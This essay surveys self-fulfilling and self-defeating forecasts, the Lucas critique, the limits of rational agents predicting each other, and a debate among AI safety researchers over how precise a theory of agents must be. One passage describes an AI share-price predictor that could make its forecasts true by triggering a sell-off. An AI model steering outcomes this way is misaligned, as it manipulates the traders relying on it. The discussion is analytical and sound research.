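In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give modern examples. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. Social scientists call the first kind of forecast self-fulfilling and the second self-defeating. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, used the term only for beliefs that are false at first and come true because people act on them, according to his definition as quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations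 in economy and finance* (2024).

Two papers of 1954 answered Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon about elections. They asked whether a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when they think she is safe. If a pollster publishes a forecast of f, her share of the vote is

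v = 0.56 − 0.4(f − 0.5)

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 56%, the candidate will win only 53.6%. Setting her vote share v equal to the forecast f gives f = 0.76/1.4, or 54.3%, so a pollster who publishes that figure will be right.

A forecast like this exists whenever the reaction has no sudden jumps. Draw a square with the published share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. The reaction is then a line from the left edge to the right edge. It has to start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it, so a pencil that never leaves the paper must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. (Votes come in whole numbers, so the real line has tiny steps, but in this election they could spoil the forecast by one vote at most.)

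An agent that always does the opposite of what it is told has a much bigger jump. If the woman on the last train always takes the front carriage when her friend says she will take the rear, and the rear when he says the front, no prediction he tells her will be correct. But he can secretly write down "front" and then tell her she will take the rear, and his written prediction will be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani called these private and public predictions. Her behaviour follows an exact and very simple rule, so the failure of every prediction announced to her does not show that she is unpredictable.

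In practice, forecasters rarely know the reaction so well. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that they would have to know how far people believe the forecast, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone finding it. According to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, polls move some voters towards the leading party and others towards the one that is behind, and researchers disagree about how strong both effects are.

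Trial and error can help if the situation repeats. If the pollster publishes 53.6% at the next identical election, the candidate wins 54.6%, and if he then publishes 54.6%, she wins 54.2%. Each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before. If the reaction were three times as strong, each error would be 1.2 times the size of the one before. A correct forecast of 52.7% would still exist, but each correction would miss it by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar theorem for machine learning. If engineers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced, the model converges as long as that influence is weak enough.

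The requirement that reactions have no jumps is a more basic limit. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers showed only that a correct public forecast is possible, and mentions a critic who thinks real reactions rarely meet this requirement. Individuals often change their minds suddenly, but a large electorate can still react smoothly if its members switch at different points. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

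There can also be several different forecasts that would each come true if announced. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and people who join a bank run are trackers. In a hypothetical bank, 5% of customers need their money today, 5% will leave it there whatever happens, and the rest will withdraw theirs if they expect more than half of the customers to do so. If everyone believes the forecast, predicting 5% withdrawals leads to 5%, and predicting 95% leads to 95%. Even someone who knew everything about the customers could not tell which will happen without knowing which forecast will be made.

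In such cases the forecaster has some control over the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an AI system that predicts share prices for people who trade on its predictions. The system could predict a fall and be right because the prediction caused a sell-off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A record of accurate public forecasts is therefore weaker evidence for a theory of agents than an equally accurate record of private ones.

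### New policies and old equations

People react to policies as well as forecasts, because they form expectations about what a government will do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this to criticise how governments compared policies. Their advisers fitted equations to past data and then used them to calculate what the economy would do under each policy. Lucas objected that the equations summarise decisions people made based on what they expected at the time. A new policy changes what people expect, so it also changes the equations.

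His best-known example concerns inflation. In his model, a baker who sees the price of bread rise cannot tell at once whether people want more bread or all prices are rising, so he bakes a little more. With made-up numbers, the result for the whole economy might be

output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation in a year when it is actually 4%, output will be 1% above trend. An economist who plotted several such years might conclude that a government can raise output by raising inflation. But if the government keeps inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend.

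The 0.5 is not a constant either. In Lucas's model it is proportional to

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, and σ² measures how hard the general level is to predict. If the two are equal, this fraction is 1/2. If erratic policy makes σ² four times as large, the fraction falls to 1/5, because a rise in the price of bread now tells the baker much less about the demand for bread.

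The errors can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, the government gives firms a tax credit for buying equipment, and firms hurry to buy if they expect the credit to end. Using cost figures from an earlier study, he calculated that a credit typically available for one year and then absent for five would raise the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as one they think is permanent.

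Lucas accepted that economists forecast well over short periods, and he thought they did so by continually adjusting their equations to recent errors. He denied only that this success is evidence of how a new policy would affect the economy. He also thought that people's responces become predictable when the government follows rules that everybody understands, because economists then know what people expect. His criticism is therefore a reason to look for a theory of agents. Equations that describe only behaviour fail when expectations change, whereas a theory of what people want and know could predict their new behaviour.

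Economists have since looked for less demanding ways to predict the effects of policy changes. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that, in a broad family of models, the economy's responses to past policy surprises are enough to calculate the effects of a different policy rule. The calculation requires that policy affect people only through the path they expect it to take. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) treats this condition as a limit on where such methods apply, not as an answer to Lucas. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an older argument that people may be slow to notice a small change, in which case the old equations will still work for a while.

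All of these methods need something that stays the same when the policy changes. For Lucas, that was mainly people's preferences, but the large studies of choices between gambles give some reason to doubt that preferences are as stable as a cart's mass.

### Agents that predict each other

Lucas hoped that people and economists would come to have the same expectations. But the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that two rational players may never come to share expectations.

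Foster and Young's example is a game in which Ann and Ben each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, Ben gives Ann a prize, and if they differ, she gives him one. When the prize is always a dollar, the game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which both choose at random with even odds. Neither can then predict the other's next move, but both know the odds, which Foster and Young count as successful prediction.

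They then make the prizes different, for example an ice cream for two heads and a milk shake for two tails, and assume that neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Ann and Ben play the game every day. If the results so far lead Ann to expect tails, she will play tails. But if Ben is good at predicting her, he will expect this and play heads, so her prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.

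This is where rationality gets in the way, because a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose Ben loses 1 whenever the pennies match, gains 1 when he wins with heads and gains 1.03 when he wins with tails. If he thinks that Ann will play heads with probability p, the average value of each choice to him is

heads: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

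tails: 1.03p − (1 − p) = 2.03p − 1

These are equal only if p = 2/4.03, or about 0.49628. If his estimate is 0.496, he will certainly play heads. On any given day, Ben's estimate can take only a finite number of values, because it depends on his initial beliefs and on what the two players have done so far. The strength of his tastes could be any number within a range, so the probability is zero that his estimate exactly equals the value that would leave him indifferent.

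The theorem covers two-player games of this kind, in which the players' interests are almost exactly opposed and every equilibrium requires both to use all their actions at random. Each player's payoffs must include small random differences that the other cannot see. Both players must choose exactly the best action and learn only from what they observe. Under these conditions, whatever the players' initial beliefs and learning rules, at least one of them will almost certainly never learn to predict the other. Patient players are harder to analyse, because they may give up a prize today to influence the other player tomorrow. For them, Foster and Young prove that good predictions would require both players to choose at random for many days in a row, which again depends on a coincidence of probability zero. The published paper claims that predictions are badly wrong in a positive fraction of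 periods. A working version claimed this for almost every period, which is more than the theorem guarantees.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy. But John Nachbar argued that this condition is very hard to meet in games like Ann and Ben's.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. In McFadden's model of commuters, a small difference in value changes the probability of each choice only slightly. If Ben chose this way, he would play heads about half the time when heads was barely better, and Ann could learn those odds. Real people may therefore be easier to predict in such games than perfectly rational players.

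The result also concerns what the players can predict, and Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regularities. If Ann and Ben each expect the other to play heads as often as in the past, and each plays the best response to that expectation, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

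Such regularities are not guaranteed when many agents predict one another. In *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, simulated agents competed for a resource, and even a little prediction made them unlikely to settle into a steady pattern. Small changes in where they started could also greatly change where they went, as in a chaotic system. Predicting further ahead helped an agent when few others did it, but hurt when most did.

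Mutual prediction is easier when agents have something to gain from agreeing. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies programs that can read each other's code. Two programs might each be written to cooperate if they can find a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, a theorem of logic ensures that both find such a proof, so each program's prediction makes the other's come true, even if they meet only once.

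### Agents with more skill than their predictor

In the debate about Ngo's essay, Kosoy argued that nobody can accurately predict what an agent will do without running it, because any program that predicts the agent accurately is itself a version of the agent. Another participant called this manifestly false, because a programmer can tell without running a program that it will never stop, or work out what a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers will output.

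In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the previous two. The simplest program for finding the fortieth number calls itself to find the thirty-ninth and the thirty-eighth, and so on down, making about 331 million calls in total. Someone with a pencil can get the same answer, 102,334,155, with about forty additions.

Kosoy replied that such shortcuts exist only in special cases. She agreed that people can predict some properties of what an agent will do, and hoped they would eventually prove safety guarantees for very capable AI, but denied that they could predict its exact output. A program that looks for good solutions turns computing power into results. Anyone who predicts its solution closely enough that the prediction is about as good a solution has also solved the problem. They must have used a similar method with similar computing power, a worse method with more, or a better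 method with less. The exceptions are easy problems, which take little skill to solve.

This answers the Fibonacci example, because the person with the pencil used a better method. But the argument is rough, and Kosoy said she did not know the right way to state it mathematically. It also applies only to new problems, because someone who has already watched an agent solve a problem can often just remember what it did.

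Chess shows what such a limit leaves open. A club player who faces a grandmaster can be nearly certain that she will win. In the rating system that chess players use, a player rated d points above her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If she is rated 2,500 and he is rated 1,700, her expected score is 0.99. Predicting her moves is much harder. If he can narrow each one down to three and has to guess among them, he has about one chance in 59,000 of getting ten in a row right. If he could always predict her moves, he could play them himself and would be as strong as she is.

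The club player can see the whole board, so he isn't missing any facts. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's explanation that uncertainty in chess comes from an inability to compute, not from the game itself. With enough computing power, the club player could predict her moves by working through the game more thoroughly than she does.

His confidence that she will win depends on her being much better than her opponent. If she played someone with the same rating, the formula would give an expected score of 0.5, and knowing her goal would hardly help anyone predict the result. His confidence also depends on being right about her goal, because a grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will probably lose.

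### Outcomes, bounds and equilibria

An agent that reacts to predictions or outperforms its predictor therefore mainly prevents predictions of its particular acts, and only by some forecasters. The outcome can still be predictable, because predicting it doesn't require knowing how the agent will reach it. For example, if a program reliably factors large numbers, anyone can predict that the factors it gives for a 300-digit number will multiply to that number, even though no other computer might be able to find them in advance.

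Some bounds hold even when the agent is completely unpredictable. In the version of the penny game with a fixed prize of one dollar, Ann can toss her coin instead of choosing a side. She will then break even on average whatever Ben does, without having to predict him. Kosoy hopes for this kind of guarantee in AI safety. It holds against any opponent who keeps to the rules of the game, but it would fail if Ben could see her coin before choosing.

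Biologists predict equilibria in much the same way. An organism's fitness also depends on what others do, but Hamilton could still calculate the share of sons at which no mother wasp gains by changing, without predicting the sex of any single egg. Economists have a harder task in one respect, because people, unlike wasps, can read a published prediction and be influenced by it.

Some physical systems also respond to forecasts. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of a weapon's fire-control system, which obeys only natural laws. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target and sends it a correction, and the missile hits. The prediction was false because the computer acted on it, but the missile still obeyed the laws of motion. An engineer who included the computer and its radio link in the calculation could have predicted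 the hit. A forecaster who announces his prediction has to include himself in the calculation in the same way. He can succeed only if some forecast is consistent with the reaction to it and he can work out what that reaction will be.

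## How precise a theory must be to be useful

By 2020, Demski and Shah both doubted that a theory of agents would ever be as exact as the theory of momentum. Demski worked on agent foundations anyway, while Shah thought the work was unlikely to help anyone build safe AI. Much of their argument was therefore about how exact a theory has to be to be useful. That depends partly on its purpose. A friend who can predict only that the woman will catch the last train knows when to collect her from her home station, but not which train door to wait beside.

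### Levels of abstraction

Shah's standard came from the way people build complicated things, in layers of abstraction that someone can use without knowing the details of the layer beneath. In the programming language Python, x + y gives the sum of any two whole numbers, however large they are. In the language C, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 can give −2,147,483,648, because the true answer doesn't fit into the usual 32 bits. C programmers therefore have to remember something about the layer beneath, and programmers call such an abstraction leaky. People can manage one leak, but a search engine has a great many layers, built by thousands of people, and if every layer leaked, each of them would have to know everyone else's exceptions.

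Shah concluded that people can build on a theory only if its predictions are extremely precise and accurate. The theory of logic gates, the circuits that combine signals standing for 1 and 0, meets this standard so well that engineers have built search engines on it, although nobody could explain a search engine in terms of gates alone. Less precise theories support conclusions about their direct subject matter, such as that overusing antibiotics will cause resistant bacteria to spread. Shah counted such conclusions as one level above the theory, and thought it very hard to build a second level on a less precise theory.

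The more levels a theory has, the more reliable each one must be, because the chance that at least one fails grows with each level. Suppose each level behaves as the next one assumes with probability 0.9, and failures are independent. Five levels will then all hold with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.59. If each level holds with probability 0.999, all five hold with probability 0.995, and it would take almost 700 levels for the probability that all hold to fall to a half.

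The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* sets out Shah's case as three premises, which he held with weak confidence:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems are at least two levels above the theories that MIRI works on.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

He counted two levels because he assumed researchers would use a theory of agents to change machine learning, and then use machine learning to build advanced AI. These are more like steps in a plan than layers of abstraction, but he thought the same principle applied. He was more hopeful about informal research on machine learning safety. Its concepts are also imprecise, but they directly concern the systems people build, so one level may be enough.

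Scaling laws suggest that accuracy is not enough either, and that a theory people can build on also has to predict the quantities used at the next level. Engineers can predict a language model's loss very well, but its scores on particular tasks, which are one level higher, usually follow no simple trend. Measuring the loss more accurately would not help predict these scores, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text.

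### Error tolerance

Filan thought that Shah underrated loose theories. People have rather vague theories of how to run a company, he said, and firms in developing countries become more productive when they receive management advice. In an experiment that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, Indian textile factories that received several months of free consulting raised their productivity by about 17% within a year. Filan's other example was the United States, whose founders debated at length how a state could secure liberty and then built a government on their conclusions. This example is weaker because it does not come from a randomized experiment. Filan agreed that neither theory is reliable enough for someone who needs a guarantee.

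Shah accepted that people had built on these theories, but only one level up. It isn't obvious how to count levels, though. A constitution sets up courts, the courts interpret laws, and companies rely on those laws when they sign contracts. This could be one level or three, so the test is less definite than counting levels makes it seem.

Filan accepted that every extra level adds something that can go wrong. But if a theory comes with known error rates, he argued, people can design the next level to survive the errors. Some of the transistors in his computer could fail and it would still work. One way to achieve this is to build three copies of a part and go with the majority. If each copy fails with probability 0.1, at least two of the three fail with probability

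3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If every level is built in triplicate, the probability that all five levels hold is 0.972<sup>5</sup> = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for single copies. Filan thought that economists could similarly model a market well even if individual traders are sometimes irrational, as long as the traders' mistakes are unrelated. If all three copies share a design fault, or all the traders believe the same rumour, the majority will be wrong.

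Shah agreed that error rates would help, but he would have been surprised if mathematical theories of agents gave error bounds tight enough to be useful, since learning theory had not produced such bounds for deep learning.

David Manheim, who studies risk and policy, thought it was wrong to judge a theory by the number of levels above it. Every move to a higher level loses some accuracy, even in physics, but physicists can move between levels because they understand a system well enough to calculate the loss. Engineers rely on the same kind of knowledge. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes, and its true strength may be up to 30% below the calculated strength, they can allow for the error by designing it for 10/0.7 ≈ 14.3 tonnes.

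Manheim's example was economics. Behavioural economists have more realistic models of individuals, but they can't say how the errors in those models affect a whole economy. He thought economists were better off assuming that agents are rational, because they can begin to measure the errors of that assumption even though they know it is wrong.

His standard seems more useful than Shah's, because researchers can apply it to a theory of any accuracy. Andrews and colleagues came close to applying it when they measured how much accuracy models of choice lose with a new group of people. Anyone building on prospect theory could allow for a loss of that size, but only with similar people and gambles.

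### Confidence without accurate prediction

Demski pointed out that biologists have built further theories on fitness. One is kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. According to a rule that Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping tends to spread if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the gene spreads if each lost offspring buys more than two extra nieces or nephews. Shah replied that he had been ignoring work of this kind, and that Ngo's essay would have been better without the example of fitness.

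Demski also said that people can be confident in a design without making accurate predictions. Someone who encrypts a message doesn't have to predict what a thief will try. A thief who tested a billion billion keys every second would need more than ten trillion years to test every 128-bit key. The sender has to make only a few assumptions, mainly that the key stays secret and that there is no faster way to break the encryption. If an argument needs only three independent assumptions, each 99% likely, the probability that all three hold is about 97%. Demski wanted a similar argument for the safety of an AI system.

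Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. He expected them to be hard to state for a real AI system, and nearly impossible to be very confident in, because the system would be at least one level above an imprecise theory. Computer security supports his caution, since attackers usually get in by stealing a password or exploiting a programming mistake rather than by guessing a key. Demski's method can still work, but only if someone can check the assumptions on the finished system.

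Some of their disagreement had little to do with precision. Shah listed three things that people at MIRI seemed to believe: that they can learn more about ideal agents, that this will help people build AI systems they understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. He agreed that there was more to learn, somewhat agreed that it would help, and doubted that it would come in time. Demski also doubted that it would come in time, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such understanding, so he worked as if there were enough time. Shah granted that rough theories are more valuable when people have to get something right on the first attempt, because they can't gather as much evidence by trial and error. So two people could agree about the nature of agency and still disagree about this research because one expects AI to leave less room for mistakes.

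### What complexity theory gives engineers

Kosoy's comparison with computational complexity theory suggests how a theory of agents could help engineers without predicting any particular agent in detail. Knowing how hard a problem is gives a designer some important hints about how to solve it, even though it doesn't reveal the best way.

If every method for solving a problem needs about 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n items, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. An engineer who knows this will stop waiting for faster computers and look for easier special cases. For some other problems, a solution is quick to check even if it is hard to find, so the engineer can at least test whatever a program suggests. Some problems can also be solved much faster when many processors share the work. One processor needs over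 a million additions, one after another, to add up 1,048,576 numbers, but enough processors adding them in pairs can finish in 20 rounds.

These hints can be misleading because complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors. The matrix multiplication methods with the best known asymptotic running times, for example, are useless in practice. Engineers with a similar theory of agents would know what to try and what to avoid, but they would still have to test what they built.

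Kosoy wants a theory that does for AI safety what complexity theory does for cryptography. In cryptography, theorists work out what guarantees a protocol can offer and under what assumptions, and engineers have to make sure those assumptions hold for a real device. The best outcome, in her view, would be a mathematical definition of an AI that does what people want, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm meets the definition or evidence as strong as cryptographers have. Failing that, theorists might prove that an impractical algorithm meets the definition, and engineers might use a practical one that resembles it.

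Her example of such a pair was Q-learning and deep Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Under certain conditions, including that it keeps trying every action in every situation, it provably learns the best actions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table, which would be far too large for most real tasks, with a neural network. DeepMind used it to play Atari video games, often better than people. The example shows that a theory can guide engineers beyond the cases it covers, but the guarantee doesn't extend to those cases, and training with a network sometimes fails to settle on good actions.

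Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about most work in agent foundations, because those plans are directly about the AI system that people would eventually build. So he objected more to the number of steps between the mathematics and the system than to the mathematics itself.

### Three cases for agent foundations

Issa Rice, who also wrote the wiki page on the debate, noticed in 2020 that people arguing about agent foundations often had different purposes in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, developed this into a fuller analysis. "Highly reliable agent designs" is the name of MIRI's main research agenda in agent foundations. They describe three cases for it, each of which claims that people can't make very advanced AI safe without this research:

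- *Deconfusion.* People are confused about matters such as how to reason under logical uncertainty, and becoming less confused would help them predict, avoid and fix safety problems. An imprecise theory might be enough for this, or even no final theory at all.
- *Precise specification.* A theory could be precise enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
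- *Prediction.* A theory could be precise enough to analyse any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands.

They also describe a weaker case, that the research has some value, which makes no claim that it should come first.

Only precise specification and prediction require a precise theory. The deconfusion case could hold even if agency, like fitness, can only be modelled approximately, and several statements by MIRI's staff fit this case best. In 2018, for example, Demski wrote that he did not think there was a "true rationality" in the world, and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had made the prediction case. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does make it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics behind the gas laws. Physicists could in principle calculate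 everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict very little of interest without statistical mechanics.

The critics reject different claims. Shah thinks an imprecise theory is too many steps away from real systems to make them safe, and he doesn't expect a precise one. Paul Christiano, who works on making machine learning safe, also seems to doubt that a precise theory exists, since he thinks the details of good reasoning may be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected that even a precise theory might be too demanding to use, and noted that AIXI had not seemed applicable to real AI systems. Ngo was enthusiastic about becoming less confused, but in 2020 he wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he feared that progress might make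 AI more powerful before anyone could make it safe.

If agency turned out to be something we could model as precisely as momentum, Christiano's objection and half of Shah's would fail. Dewey's and Dai's objections would still apply, because an exact theory could be impractical or dangerous.

Rice and Manheim combine the cases into a logical formula, in which the research deserves priority only if AI safety matters, work on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three cases is right. Some made-up numbers show how much then depends on precision. Suppose someone gives deconfusion a 30% chance of being right. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a precise theory exists and a 50% chance that it would help if it did, which gives precise specification 10%, and she gives prediction 5%. If these are independent, the chance that at least one case is right is

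1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 40%

If she then became certain that no precise theory exists, her figure would fall to 30%. With these numbers, she should care more about whether a rough theory would help than about whether an exact one exists. Someone who began with a low opinion of deconfusion should care more about whether an exact theory exists.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more levels, and imprecise if it can support at most one. The problem is that this makes Shah's premise about imprecise theories true by definition, so evidence can't count for or against it, just as it can't for the Price equation. Engineers need to know how many levels a theory with a given measured accuracy will support. Manheim criticised this definition when Rice first proposed it, but their joint paper keeps it.

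### Theory without experiments

A theory can have exact definitions and correct proofs but describe nothing real, and scientists normally guard against this by experiment. In August 2025, Altair explained why his work in agent foundations includes no experiments. The agents he is most concerned about don't exist yet, and he thinks creating them just to study them would be far too dangerous. He thinks existing AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He also thinks agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of, so theorists can study it without examining any particular agent. He cited as precedents cosmologists, who can't experiment on the early universe, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactors and bombs mostly worked on the first attempt.

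These precedents support only part of his argument. Cosmologists test their theories against very precise measurements of radiation left over from the early universe. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, they built more than a dozen smaller piles of uranium and graphite to measure how neutrons multiplied. In both cases, scientists could do without an experiment that was impossible or dangerous because they had plenty of other data.

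The strongest criticism came from an anonymous reader, who wrote that if Altair can't think of a relevant experiment, he has "precisely zero means" of discovering that his theories don't suit the problem. He could keep proving theorems forever, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that any real agent satisfies those assumptions. The reader pointed out that people and language models are both available to study, and that experiments on language models are cheap. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it is unclear why it should apply to the first very powerful AI, which may be just as messy.

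Altair called this an exaggeration. By "experiments" he had meant things like running code on neural networks, not all contact with reality. He said he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he will look for ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable description of early theoretical work, but outsiders can't tell whether he is making progress until the theory makes a claim that could turn out false.

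Much of the argument was about why Turing studied computation. Altair had written that he did it so that people could build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement follows from the axioms of logic, and Turing proved that there isn't one. Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history. If the readers are right, Turing's success is even more striking, because a definition he invented for a problem in logic turned out to describe every ordinary computer built since.

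Turing, however, reached his definition by analysing how real people calculate with a pencil and squared paper. In 1936, a "computer" was usually a person who did this work. He needed no experiment, because everyone knew what following a rule on paper involves. Altair thinks researchers now have similarly good experience of agents, but this is more doubtful. A clerk's arithmetic can be checked line by line, whereas experiments on how people choose between gambles have repeatedly contradicted theorists' assumptions.

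Another reader, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a theory of matter at energies far beyond any experiment. He said that researchers who study ideal superintelligent agents develop theories that can't be tested. Altair replied that most of the field does not work this way, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is a better aim than the one in his post, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim there that experiments on existing models would be no use to him. If his theory predicts how those models behave, experiments on them can correct it.

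Cole Wyeth, who works on theories related to AIXI, made a prediction that researchers could already test. He expected language models, without extra training, to predict sequences produced by random programs reasonably well, where shorter programs are more likely, as in AIXI's beliefs. An experiment apparently confirmed this. Wyeth called the connection to his theory very loose, and a model good at finding patterns might do well at this task even if his theory is wrong. The experiment was still a real test because the models could have failed.

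Theorists can also learn from experiments what they need to explain. Mateusz Bagiński, who had some sympathy with Altair's position, suggested that agency might turn out to be more like the complex systems that biologists study, and gave the example of Kleiber's law. In the 1930s, Max Kleiber found that the energy an animal uses at rest grows roughly as its weight to the power of ¾, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997, Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the ¾ exponent from the geometry of branching networks such as blood vessels. Biologists still dispute the derivation, but nobody would have known to look for one without Kleiber's measurements.
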